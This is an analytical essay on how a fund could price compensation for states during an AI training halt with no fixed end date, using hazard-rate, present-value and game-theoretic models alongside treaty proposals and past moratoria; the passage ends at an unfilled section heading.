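# Costing compensation when an AI pause has no fixed end date

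## What a conditional halt is and what compensation would cover

An AI pause is a proposed stop to training the most capable AI systems, usually on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to make stronger ones safe. Some proposals set a fixed length for the pause, while others would end it only when certain conditions are met, such as researchers having proven methods for controlling the systems they build. A pause that lasts until such conditions are met, however long that takes, is a conditional halt, and the conditions are its end criteria.

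Some states would lose more than others from a halt of this kind. The United States and China host most of the leading developers. The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan supply machines and chips the industry depends on, and many countries with almost no AI industry still expect to gain from better models. One way to win the consent of states that stand to lose is to pay them. No fund for that purpose exists, and designing one would be difficult because a yearly payment can be roughly estimated, but nobody can say how many years it would continue. A promise to pay for as long as the halt continues is an open-ended liability, meaning that its total depends on how long an event lasts and has no stated maximum.

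### What would stop

To train a model, a company runs a vast number of calculations over text, code and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the output is good. Frontier training means runs intended to produce models at least as good as the best that exist. These runs need compute, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as specialized chips plus the data centers and electricity that run them. A company can use the same chips for capability research (training stronger models and running the experiments behind them), for safety research, or for running existing models for customers (inference). A halt stops capability research but allows safety research and inference. Much of the disagreement about what a halt would cost is about how much the spare chips are worth in those remaining uses.

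In the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose to prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and monitor runs above 10^22. MIRI is a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. The ban would cover more than frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so new runs of either size would be barred. The treaty would also move any cluster of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university lab owns. Many more states could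 therefore claim a loss than have a leading AI company.

### An end date or end criteria

In 2023 Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as The Indian Express recounts in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The letter set no maximum length, but somebody paying for such a pause could have estimated the cost by multiplying a monthly loss by six and adding a margin.

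If a halt ends only when certain criteria are met, nobody knows in advance how long it will last. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, asking for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The ban would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The public could still refuse after scientists reached consensus, so even perfect knowledge of how the research will go wouldn't be enough to predict the end date.

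The MIRI draft would likewise postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, a wait it puts at "potentially decades". Parties would hold a review conference every three years. Any fundamental change would need consensus in an Executive Council that starts out as the United States and China, so either could keep the restrictions in force when the other wanted to lift them. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to cooperate while the coalition made sure it did not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence. That notice period is about the only length of time in the text that a funder could rely on.

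*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does give dates for its pause. As outlined in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They stop frontier work in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. This five-year pause is part of a detailed plan of how events might go, and it would be a mistake for a real treaty to count on 2040 as an expiry date. Writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small, and that he and his colleagues do not think the field is just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

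A third proposal, the "hardwired pause", differs from the others in that its length would depend partly on how long it stayed hard to evade. Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, who belong to the group behind it, explained it in Mint in 2026. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips that can only run approved ones, some with a model's design and weights built into the circuit. Older chips capable of training would be phased out as the new ones arrived. Evasion would be hard at first because anyone training well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to disguise their purpose throughout. As training methods grow more efficient, though, fewer chips will be needed, and they will be easier to hide. The Berkeley academics think the pause could hold for ten years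 or longer, depending partly on how fast efficiency improves.

These figures measure different things. MIRI's decades are a guess at how long the safety work might need, while the Berkeley decade is an estimate of how long governments could maintain the halt. If the work needs longer than governments can maintain the halt, it ends in breakout (a party resumes, secretly or openly, the training it had agreed to stop) with the end criteria unmet, and a compensation agreement would have to settle in advance what anyone is owed then. The range is also wide enough to matter a lot to a treasury. At a purely illustrative 10 billion dollars a year, five years cost 50 billion dollars and thirty years cost 300 billion.

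### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has made one small stop with no fixed end date. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". But a paragraph of the essay, reproduced in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the delay will last "at least six weeks, from November to January". Its main purpose is to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei added that Anthropic will extend the delay, with no stated maximum, if it is not satisfied with progress by January,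 according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that Anthropic alone decides when the work counts as ready, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

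Anthropic's six-week pause is weak evidence of what a halt costs. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei writing of "costly delays", yet the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of his essay. That rise is little evidence either, because Anthropic joined MSCI's global stock indexes when trading ended that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy its shares. The bigger problem is that Anthropic stopped while its rivals carried on. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A halt that bound everyone would remove most of that competitive loss but leave other kinds of loss, and six weeks at one company provide almost no evidence about those.

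Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, with the responsible agency able to extend the wait (マイナビニュース, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Another of his principles would let authorities block the training or deployment of models that reach a given capability level without matching safety and security. He presents this as pacing, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* contrasts his checkpoints with an open-ended pause. But a developer that fails a checkpoint faces something close to an open-ended pause, because its training stops until it can show the required safety properties, however long that takes.

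### One-off, running and growing losses

A state would be compensated for losses that change in different ways as the halt continues. For costing, these differences matter more than which industry bears the losses.

A halt causes a one-off loss at the start, because companies have bought or ordered equipment on the assumption that training would continue, and part of it loses its value. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with many of the commitments stretching years ahead. This is promised spending, and only a fraction of it would be lost. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the halt lasts long enough to make the equipment obsolete. Chips left idle for six weeks can be used again, but after ten years they are scrap, so it makes little difference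 whether a halt lasts eight years or twelve.

Running losses are about the same each year. They include wages for staff who can no longer do the work they were hired for, and sales that a new model would have brought in. Employers can recover some of these losses by moving staff to other work. マイナビニュース reported that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from training and inference teams to safety and similar work during its delay, and is moving more than 100 others. Employers could do the same under a national halt, up to the number of people that safety research can usefully absorb.

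Growing losses are benefits forgone because better models never arrive. In the first year of a halt the best available model is a year behind where it would have been, and in the tenth year it is ten years behind. Amodei expects AI's gains to fall in medicine, science and poverty reduction, so this loss reaches countries that have no chips or AI companies at all. It may also accelerate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a feedback in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors, and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. (Faster progress on such tasks need not mean proportionally larger economic gains.)

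In the simplest case, a halt costs a state a lump sum *F* at the outset and then *r* + *g* × *t* in year *t*, where *r* is the running loss and *g* is the amount by which the forgone benefit rises each year. Linear growth is a simplification, but it is enough to show how the bill depends on what a scheme covers. The bill for *F* alone could be calculated before the halt begins, the bill for *r* is proportional to the halt's length, and the bill for *g* rises faster than the length does. Auditors can check equipment and payrolls, but for *g* they would need to forecast what the unbuilt models would have been worth, and that forecast gets less reliable with every year of the halt.

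### Would the net loss be small?

Most of those proposing a halt think much of today's AI use could continue. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe applications. *The Closing Window* (2026), which outlines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, also permits inference on existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. The Berkeley academics expect states to keep benefiting economically from inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one way to enforce a temporary American pause, which is to require companies to use all their compute for inference. If spare training chips can serve customers, most of the one-off loss goes away. Some companies might even gain. The Berkeley academics warn that existing frontier developers could become privileged monopolists, since no newcomer could train a rival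 model.

I find this convincing for a short halt, and for the one-off loss under rules that let existing chips keep working. It is weaker for the hardwired pause, which retires all training-capable chips, and for states whose firms depend on improving each generation of chips, because the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips. It doesn't address the growing loss. Inference on a 2035 model would still be worth something in 2045, but a state that had waited ten years would be claiming for the difference between that model and the one it might have had.

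Whether that difference counts as a loss depends on the baseline. The loss is enormous compared with safe, uninterrupted progress, but it may be negative compared with a race that, according to Scher and colleagues, many experts give around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In the game that *Agreements Have a Clock* models, a joint pause raises the payoff of both leading powers, because catastrophe risk and development costs fall while neither power falls behind the other. This result follows from the payoffs the model assumes. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will not accept those payoffs, and it is also the most likely to ask for money.

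Amodei's position shows why the baseline must be specified. He objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because the benefits of AI are great. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, wants him to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined. If a state with Amodei's objections answered yes, verification would matter far more to it than payment. If it answered no, its main objection would be the forgone benefits, and compensation would have to cover the growing loss, which is the hardest to price.

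### What reluctant states are offered now

The existing offers are mostly in kind. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging participation with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. MIRI's summary of the draft's fifteen articles covers budgets, inspections, disputes, sanctions and, in the extreme case, military action against facilities developing superintelligence, but it includes no compensation fund. The closest thing to one is the International Science and Technology Center, which let nuclear scientists from the Soviet Union take up peaceful work instead of developing weapons. It is cited as a precedent for the article on verifying research restrictions.

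The Berkeley academics would let inference continue and, with adequate cooperation, would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" where declared and transparent research could still use training-capable chips. Their article mentions no payments to states that lose. They rely on each government recognizing that it may gain less immediately from cheating than it would lose if the agreement collapsed. Plan A, as outlined in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the United States and China reciprocity: each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

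Compensation in kind has the same costing problem. A state that promises a reluctant partner access to its data centers for as long as the halt lasts takes on an open-ended liability in chips and electricity.

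## What decides how long the halt lasts

A conditional halt can end in two ways. Researchers may meet the end criteria, after which all parties agree to resume training, or the agreement may fail first because a party violates it or withdraws. A treasury that owes money for every year of the halt needs to estimate how likely each ending is. The time it takes to meet the criteria depends mostly on how hard the safety problem is. The agreement is more likely to fail if cheating becomes easier and more tempting as the years pass.

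### If the termination rate were known

The termination rate is the chance per year that the halt ends, given that it has not yet ended. Statisticians call it the hazard rate. Leave failure aside for now, and suppose researchers meet the criteria at a constant rate of *λ* a year. The probability that the halt is still running after *t* years is then e^(−*λt*), and its expected length is 1/*λ*. At a rate of 0.5 a year it lasts two years on average, and at 0.05 it lasts twenty. (The rate applies continuously, so 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of ending within the first twelve months, a little less than half.)

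If everyone knows the rate, the expected remaining time never changes. A halt with a rate of 0.05 per year is expected to last twenty years from the first day. If it is still running ten years later, it is expected to last another twenty, because the ten-year wait was bad luck and no evidence of how much longer the halt will last. This would be fairly comfortable for a funder, whose forecast would be long but stable.

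### If nobody knows the rate

Take an illustrative fund that pays 10 billion dollars a year, and suppose its advisers give equal odds to two views. On one view, making AI safe is mostly engineering, and the termination rate is 0.5 a year. On the other it needs science that nobody has yet, and the rate is 0.05. (These rates and odds are as invented as the 10 billion dollars.) The chance that the halt outlasts *t* years is the average of the two cases:

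½ e^(−0.5*t*) + ½ e^(−0.05*t*)

The halt has a median length of about 3.6 years and a mean of 11, with a 5% chance of lasting more than about 46 years. The mean is about three times the median because the slow case, which has a 50% chance and averages twenty years, contributes ten of the eleven years.

The advisers can now treat each year the halt continues as evidence for the slow rate. A halt with the fast rate has only an 8% chance of lasting five years, while a halt with the slow rate has a 78% chance. If the halt is still running after five years, the odds have therefore moved from even to about nine to one in favour of the slow rate, and the expected time remaining has risen to about 18 years.

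| Years elapsed | Chance the halt lasts this long | Probability that the rate is the slow one | Expected years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 11.0 |
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 13.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 71% | 14.8 |
| 5 | 43% | 90% | 18.3 |
| 10 | 31% | 99% | 19.8 |

A funder who planned to pay for 11 years and has paid for five would now expect to pay for 23 years in total. This can happen even if the researchers are working as well as ever, and the chance of it was 43% from the start.

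The advisers might allow for a range of rates instead of two. A common choice is to describe beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution with shape *k* and time constant *β* in years. Averaging over the possible rates gives a chance of (*β*/(*β* + *t*))^*k* that the halt outlasts *t* years. This is the Lomax distribution, which is heavy-tailed, so very long halts are more likely than under any constant known rate. If *k* is above 1, the mean length is *β*/(*k* − 1), and the expected remainder after *t* years is (*β* + *t*)/(*k* − 1), which grows linearly for as long as the halt continues.

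If *k* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite even though every halt ends eventually, because rates very close to zero carry too much weight. With *k* = 1 and *β* = 4 years, the median halt lasts four years, 9% of halts last more than forty, and 1% last more than four hundred. No treaty lasts four hundred years, so something else will cut off the tail, whether a failure of the agreement or a cap on payments. The expected bill then depends heavily on where the cutoff falls, and improving the best guess about the difficulty of the research does little to reduce that dependence.

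### What the research has to achieve

A constant rate assumes that each year of research has the same chance of success, however much research came before. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt uses a different simplification, in which researchers solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of resources, *D*, and not at all before. If *D* were known and spending steady, the remaining wait would shrink by a year every year. Doubling the research budget would halve the remaining wait, so a fund might save on compensation by spending more on research.

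When *D* is unknown, the forecast again grows as time passes without success. Suppose the problem could take anywhere from one to a hundred years at the current budget, with the odds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to take between one and ten years as between ten and a hundred. The expected wait is 21 or 22 years at the outset. After ten years without success, it is a further 29 years. It starts to fall only as the assumed hundred-year limit gets closer.

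In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M economist Li Gan works out how the productivity of safety research bears on a delay. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge *S*, which multiplies the danger of every later model by e^(−*S*), so each addition of about 0.69 to the stock halves the danger. Danger here is the monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of human control. In Gan's scenario the strongest model has a hazard of 2.82 a month before any safety knowledge, and the regulator's ceiling is 0.0492. The hazard must therefore fall by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. If a lab put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the paper's central estimate of productivity. The minimum time in months is

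ln(*h*/*c*) / (0.236 × *a*)

where *h* is the unprotected hazard, *c* is the ceiling and *a* is productivity relative to the central estimate. At *a* = 1 this comes to 17.2 months.

In this formula, the length of the halt depends much more on productivity, meaning how fast research reduces danger, than on how strict the ceiling is. Making the ceiling ten times stricter adds about ten months. Halving productivity adds 17 months, and cutting it to a tenth stretches the minimum to more than 14 years. Nobody has measured productivity, and negotiators may spend a lot of effort on the ceiling. Gan fits his central estimate of productivity to a judgment by the AI Futures Project that outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Treating those measures as a 12-month pause is his own assumption. In a simulation where a lab slows down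 just enough to stay under the ceiling, the delay is 12 months at the central productivity, 25 at half of it and 52 at a quarter.

Uncertainty about productivity therefore has the same effect as uncertainty about the termination rate. In both cases the halt's length is inversely proportional to an unknown number, so the average length depends mostly on the chance that the number is very small. With even odds between the central productivity and a tenth of it, the minimum time averages about 95 months. Averaging the two productivities before applying the formula would give 31 months.

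If research is like buying lottery tickets, a funder learns along the way only that nobody has won yet. If knowledge accumulates and someone can measure it, a year of research would show roughly how productive the work is, and the funder could quickly narrow the forecast of how long the halt will last. The regulator in Gan's model never observes productivity, and it isn't clear that a real regulator could.

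A halt might also slow the research meant to end it, because researchers could study only existing models, and what they learn may not carry over to stronger ones. Gan tests a case in which half the knowledge fails to carry over to the strongest model and safety research would have become three times as productive by the time that model was reached. An immediate pause would then need 35.5 months of learning to stay under the ceiling, about twice as long as when all knowledge carries over and productivity stays constant. Someone who thinks safety research needs frontier models should therefore expect a conditional halt to be long, and could reasonably take that as an argument for halting later. But a later halt would also mean pausing on a more dangerous model.

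### How the agreement could fail first

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, is about how long two rivals would keep preferring to comply. In its scenario, the leader and a follower six months behind it both stop capability research and continue safety research. The danger is that one of them secretly resumes capability research.

If the follower does so, it advances through its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

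Computing power keeps growing while the pause lasts. In the model it doubles every six months, but because extra compute brings diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. A secret program that starts later therefore moves faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change, since both are frozen.

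The catch-up time is also the time the leader has to discover the breakout and restart its own program. Suppose inspectors would discover cheating at a rate of *m* per month. Their chance of doing so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan gives honest compliance a payoff of 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0, which is what a cheat gets after being caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

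3.2 e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. This is a surprisingly weak requirement. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that follows these payoffs, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Inspections cost money, however, and in the model they reduce each country's payoff by 27 units per unit of *m*. Neither country would accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a minimum window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but the inspections would reduce each country's payoff by more than it gains from cooperating.

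The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to *Agreements Have a Clock*'s main example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart after a discovery | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
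| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each side will spend on inspections. The 31.8-month figure comes from an example in which the pause lasts a fixed 36 months. After month 31.8, a breakout would no longer have time to succeed before the scheduled restart, so the model stops applying. With monitoring that cheap, a conditional halt could hold somewhat longer, but because it has no scheduled restart, it would never get the protection of an approaching end date.

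All the payoffs are assumed, so it would be a mistake to put the resulting dates in a budget. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to national survival and strategic control, and he calls the last supportable date a conditional boundary, not an estimate of a treaty's lifetime. The dates also change a lot when he changes his assumptions. When he replaces the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When he lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, cooperation is worth less and is supportable only until month 0.1.

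The direction of the result is more robust than the dates, but it depends on compute continuing to grow, an assumption Gan lists among the paper's limitations. A treaty could limit that growth. The hardwired pause would end the production of training-capable chips, while Scher and colleagues' proposal would track every new AI chip and also restrict research into algorithms. In the model, if neither compute nor methods improved, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. How long a halt can hold therefore depends partly on how much its members spend on controlling chips and research.

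The model also leaves out third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A US-Chinese agreement that nobody enforced globally would fail once the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years.

Compensation itself could affect how long the agreement holds. In the model, paying a country only while both sides comply would work much like matched safety research, by making compliance worth more to that country. In the main example, moving 0.1 units of payoff from the leader to the follower reduces the minimum window from 6.89 months to about 6.1, so cooperation can be supported for roughly three more months. The gain is smaller than with matched safety research because a leader that has paid compensation is willing to spend less on inspections.

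### Both endings together

A risk of failure shortens the expected halt. If the illustrative fund's two cases also carry a constant failure rate of 0.05 a year, again an invented figure, the total termination rate is 0.55 in the fast case and 0.10 in the slow one. The mean length falls from 11 years to 5.9, and the 95th percentile falls from 46 years to 23. The mean can also no longer be infinite, because this failure rate limits the expected length to at most 20 years. But about 30% of the halts now end in failure, with the criteria unmet, and a treasury that looked only at expected length would judge a fragile agreement cheaper than a solid one.

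The longer the halt lasts, the more likely it is to end by failure. At the start of the illustrative halt, the average rate at which researchers meet the criteria is 0.275 a year, against 0.05 for failure, so a halt that ended on the first day would have a 15% chance of ending by failure. That chance rises to 35% if the halt is still going after five years, because the advisers have become more pessimistic about the research, and to nearly half after ten. These figures assume a constant failure rate. If Gan is right that deterrence gets more expensive as compute grows, failure will become more likely than success sooner. On the same invented odds, there is a 69% chance that researchers still haven't met the criteria by month 18.9.

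Meeting the criteria in one country may not be enough either. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish developing top-level AI can end the danger from the other's program. If it can't, the chance is 79%, because the other country does less safety research and still completes its program. End criteria that cover both countries' programs would be safer, but the halt would then last until the slower country met them.

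### How long past moratoria lasted

Governments and scientists have halted risky work before, and the halts often lasted longer than planned. In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing money for "gain-of-function" studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The Department of Health and Human Services said the accompanying review was meant to produce a new federal policy on such research. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explained that the moratorium would last until the executive branch adopted that policy, so it had no fixed end date. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected the process to end in 2015. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, 38 months after it began and about two years later than expected.

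The pause lasted more than twice as long as planned, even though it was an easier case than an AI halt would be. To end it, the government needed a risk-benefit assessment, recommendations from an advisory board and a written policy. It controlled most of that work, and none of it required a scientific discovery. The pause was also narrower, since it cut off federal funding and, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, only asked researchers to stop their work until the risk assessment was complete.

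In an earlier halt, researchers working with the H5N1 bird flu virus announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, after two groups made the virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, describes the pause as having lasted a year. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 for a planned two years, but the closure lasted about 32. The whaling moratorium was due for review by 1990 and is still in force. By contrast, the biologists who called for a stop to some recombinant DNA experiments in July 1974 agreed at a conference the following February that most of the work could resume with safeguards, roughly on the schedule they had proposed.

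These five cases are not a random sample. AI Impacts, a research group, used the solution times of famous mathematical conjectures as a guide to how long open problems in AI might take. It warned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures if someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may be better known. Moratoria probably have a similar selection bias. The cod closure is famous partly because it lasted so long, while a pause that ended quietly on time is easy to overlook. The whaling moratorium has not ended, so leaving it out would make halts look too short, and counting only its years so far would understate its length. The cases also had different conditions for ending, including the recovery of fish stocks, which research funding could not speed up. They are a reason to distrust an official's expected end date, but a funder can't use them to determine whether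 the termination rate for an AI halt is closer to 0.5 or to 0.05.

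## From a yearly payment to a total liability

A fund that promises to pay for as long as a conditional halt lasts can still estimate what the promise is worth. The usual measure is expected present value, which discounts future payments to their value today using an interest rate, then averages the total over every length the halt might have. For the illustrative fund that pays 10 billion dollars a year, with even odds on a fast and a slow termination rate, the expected present value is about 72 billion dollars. The figure is finite because the yearly payment stays flat. If the payment grows quickly enough, as compensation for forgone benefits might, the average has no finite value.

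### A flat payment

Call the yearly payment *c*, the discount rate *r* and the termination rate *λ*. (Earlier *r* stood for the running loss. From here on it is the discount rate.) A dollar due in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) today, because that smaller sum would grow into a dollar if the fund invested it now. The fund owes the dollar only if the halt is still running, which has a probability of e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future years gives the expected present value:

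*c* / (*r* + *λ*)

The termination rate has the same effect as an increase in the discount rate. A 5% yearly chance that payments stop reduces the value of a distant payment as much as adding five percentage points to the discount rate would. The formula assumes that the fund pays continuously and that interest rates don't depend on how long the halt lasts.

If compensation is 10 billion dollars a year and the discount rate is 3%, the fast case (a termination rate of 0.5 a year) costs 10/(0.03 + 0.5), or 18.9 billion. The slow case (0.05 a year) costs 10/(0.03 + 0.05), or 125 billion. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected cost is 72 billion, of which the slow case contributes 62.5 billion. Each ten percentage points of probability that the advisers shift from the fast case to the slow case adds about 10.6 billion.

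Two easy mistakes give the wrong total. The first is to average the termination rates before calculating the cost. The average of 0.5 and 0.05 is 0.275, and 10/0.305 is only 33 billion, less than half the right answer. This treats the halt as moderately short, when it could be either short or very long. Compared with a moderately short halt, a very long one adds far more to the bill than a short one saves. The second mistake is to treat the mean length of 11 years as certain, which gives 94 billion, almost a third too high. Very long halts raise the mean length, but discounting reduces what they add to the bill, since a dollar due in year 30 is worth only about 41 cents today.

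The discount rate also matters, though less than the probability of the slow case. The expected bill is 93 billion at a 1% rate and 59 billion at 5%. If payments also stopped when the agreement collapsed, the expected bill at 3% would fall from 72 billion to 47 billion, using the invented failure rate of 0.05 a year from earlier.

The total dollars paid under a flat yearly payment have no upper limit, but their present value does. At a 3 percent discount rate, 10 billion dollars a year is worth at most 10/0.03, or 333 billion, today, even if the halt never ends. The same limit applies under the heavy-tailed distributions. The one with a median length of four years and an infinite mean gives an expected cost of about 75 billion, hardly more than the two-case version. A treasury would therefore be mistaken to refuse a flat promise on the grounds that its cost was infinite.

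It might still refuse because the cost is so uncertain. Half of the illustrative halts would cost less than about $34 billion in present value, and one in twenty would cost more than $250 billion. A fund that started with $72 billion and earned 3% a year would be empty after about eight years, and the halt would have a 34% chance of still running then.

The estimate also rises as the fund pays, because each year without an end makes the slow case more likely:

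| Years elapsed, halt still running | Expected present value of the remaining payments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 billion dollars |
| 1 | 84 billion |
| 2 | 94 billion |
| 5 | 115 billion |
| 10 | 124 billion |

After five years, the illustrative fund would have paid out 50 billion dollars and would owe more than at the start. An accountant who revalued the liability every year would report a loss each time, even if everyone's forecasts had been correct given what they knew.

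### A payment that grows

Now suppose the yearly payment grows by a proportion *g* each year, to keep up with a growing loss. Growth works against discounting and termination, so the expected present value becomes

*c* / (*r* + *λ* − *g*)

as long as *g* is smaller than *r* + *λ*. In the slow case that limit is 8% a year. For a payment that starts at an illustrative 10 billion dollars, with the discount rate still at 3%, the totals are:

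| Growth of the payment per year | Fast case | Slow case | Expected bill at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 billion | 125 billion | 72 billion |
| 5% | 20.8 billion | 333 billion | 177 billion |
| 7% | 21.7 billion | 1,000 billion | 511 billion |
| 10% | 23.3 billion | No finite value | No finite value |

At 10% growth, the payment rises faster than discounting and the chance that the halt has ended reduce it. Each year therefore adds more to the expected bill than the year before, and the total grows without limit. The liability is unbounded in this sense, even though every individual halt ends and its bill is finite. No amount that a treasury could set aside today would equal the expected bill, even with a 50% chance of the cheap fast case.

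A cutoff would make the total cost finite but leave a very wide range of possible totals. If payments growing at 10% stopped after 20 years at the latest, the slow case would cost about $250 billion. It would cost $860 billion with a 50-year cutoff and $3.2 trillion with a 100-year cutoff.

The 8% limit also comes from the two-case example, in which the advisers are sure that the termination rate is at least 0.05. A gamma distribution would give some weight to rates arbitrarily close to zero, which would lower the limit to the discount rate of 3%. Any steady growth above that would make the expected bill infinite.

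The result depends on compound growth. If the loss instead rises by a fixed amount each year, as in the simple model used earlier to separate the kinds of loss, its expected present value is that amount divided by (*r* + *λ*)², which is always finite when the rate is known. A loss that starts at zero and rises by $1 billion a year would cost $3.6 billion in the fast case and $156 billion in the slow one, or about $80 billion on average. This would roughly double the cost of the flat payment, but a funder could still calculate the total. Whether the promise can be costed at all therefore depends on whether forgone AI benefits would compound or rise by a fixed amount each year, which is a question about models that nobody has built.

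### Which losses limit themselves

Compensation for idle equipment is naturally limited to what the equipment was worth when the halt began. Suppose a state's companies have idle chips and data centers worth an illustrative 50 billion dollars, and a fund pays them rent of 10 billion a year. At a 3% discount rate, the rent covers the full value after about 5.4 years. Payments should then stop, because the owners have received as much as if they had sold everything on the first day of the halt. With that limit, the bill can't exceed 50 billion however long the halt lasts, and the expected bill falls from 72 billion to about 31 billion.

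The right limit is probably lower, because chips lose value every year with or without a halt, and owners can still sell them or use them for inference. An owner might well have bought new chips after five years and kept earning, but a claim for those profits belongs with the forgone benefits, because the owner never bought the chips. A scheme that paid rent on idle chips indefinitely would therefore be compensating owners for forgone business, and if it also paid separately for forgone benefits, it would pay for the same loss twice.

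Compensation for lost wages is less reliably limited. If only people employed on the day of the halt can claim, nobody can be owed more than wages for the rest of their career, and the number of claimants should fall as people retire or find other work. In the formula, a steady departure rate of 10% a year has the same effect as adding 10 percentage points to the interest rate. It would reduce the illustrative fund's expected bill from 72 billion dollars to 36 billion. That saving depends on people leaving. Canada made nearly the same assumption about its fishery workers in 1994, with poor results.

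Compensation for forgone benefits has no comparable ceiling. A model that nobody trained has no purchase price, so a funder can never pay for it in full. Each year also brings a new loss, so compensating a state for the first nineteen years of missing medical progress does not cover the twentieth.

### Temporary and permanent loss in American law

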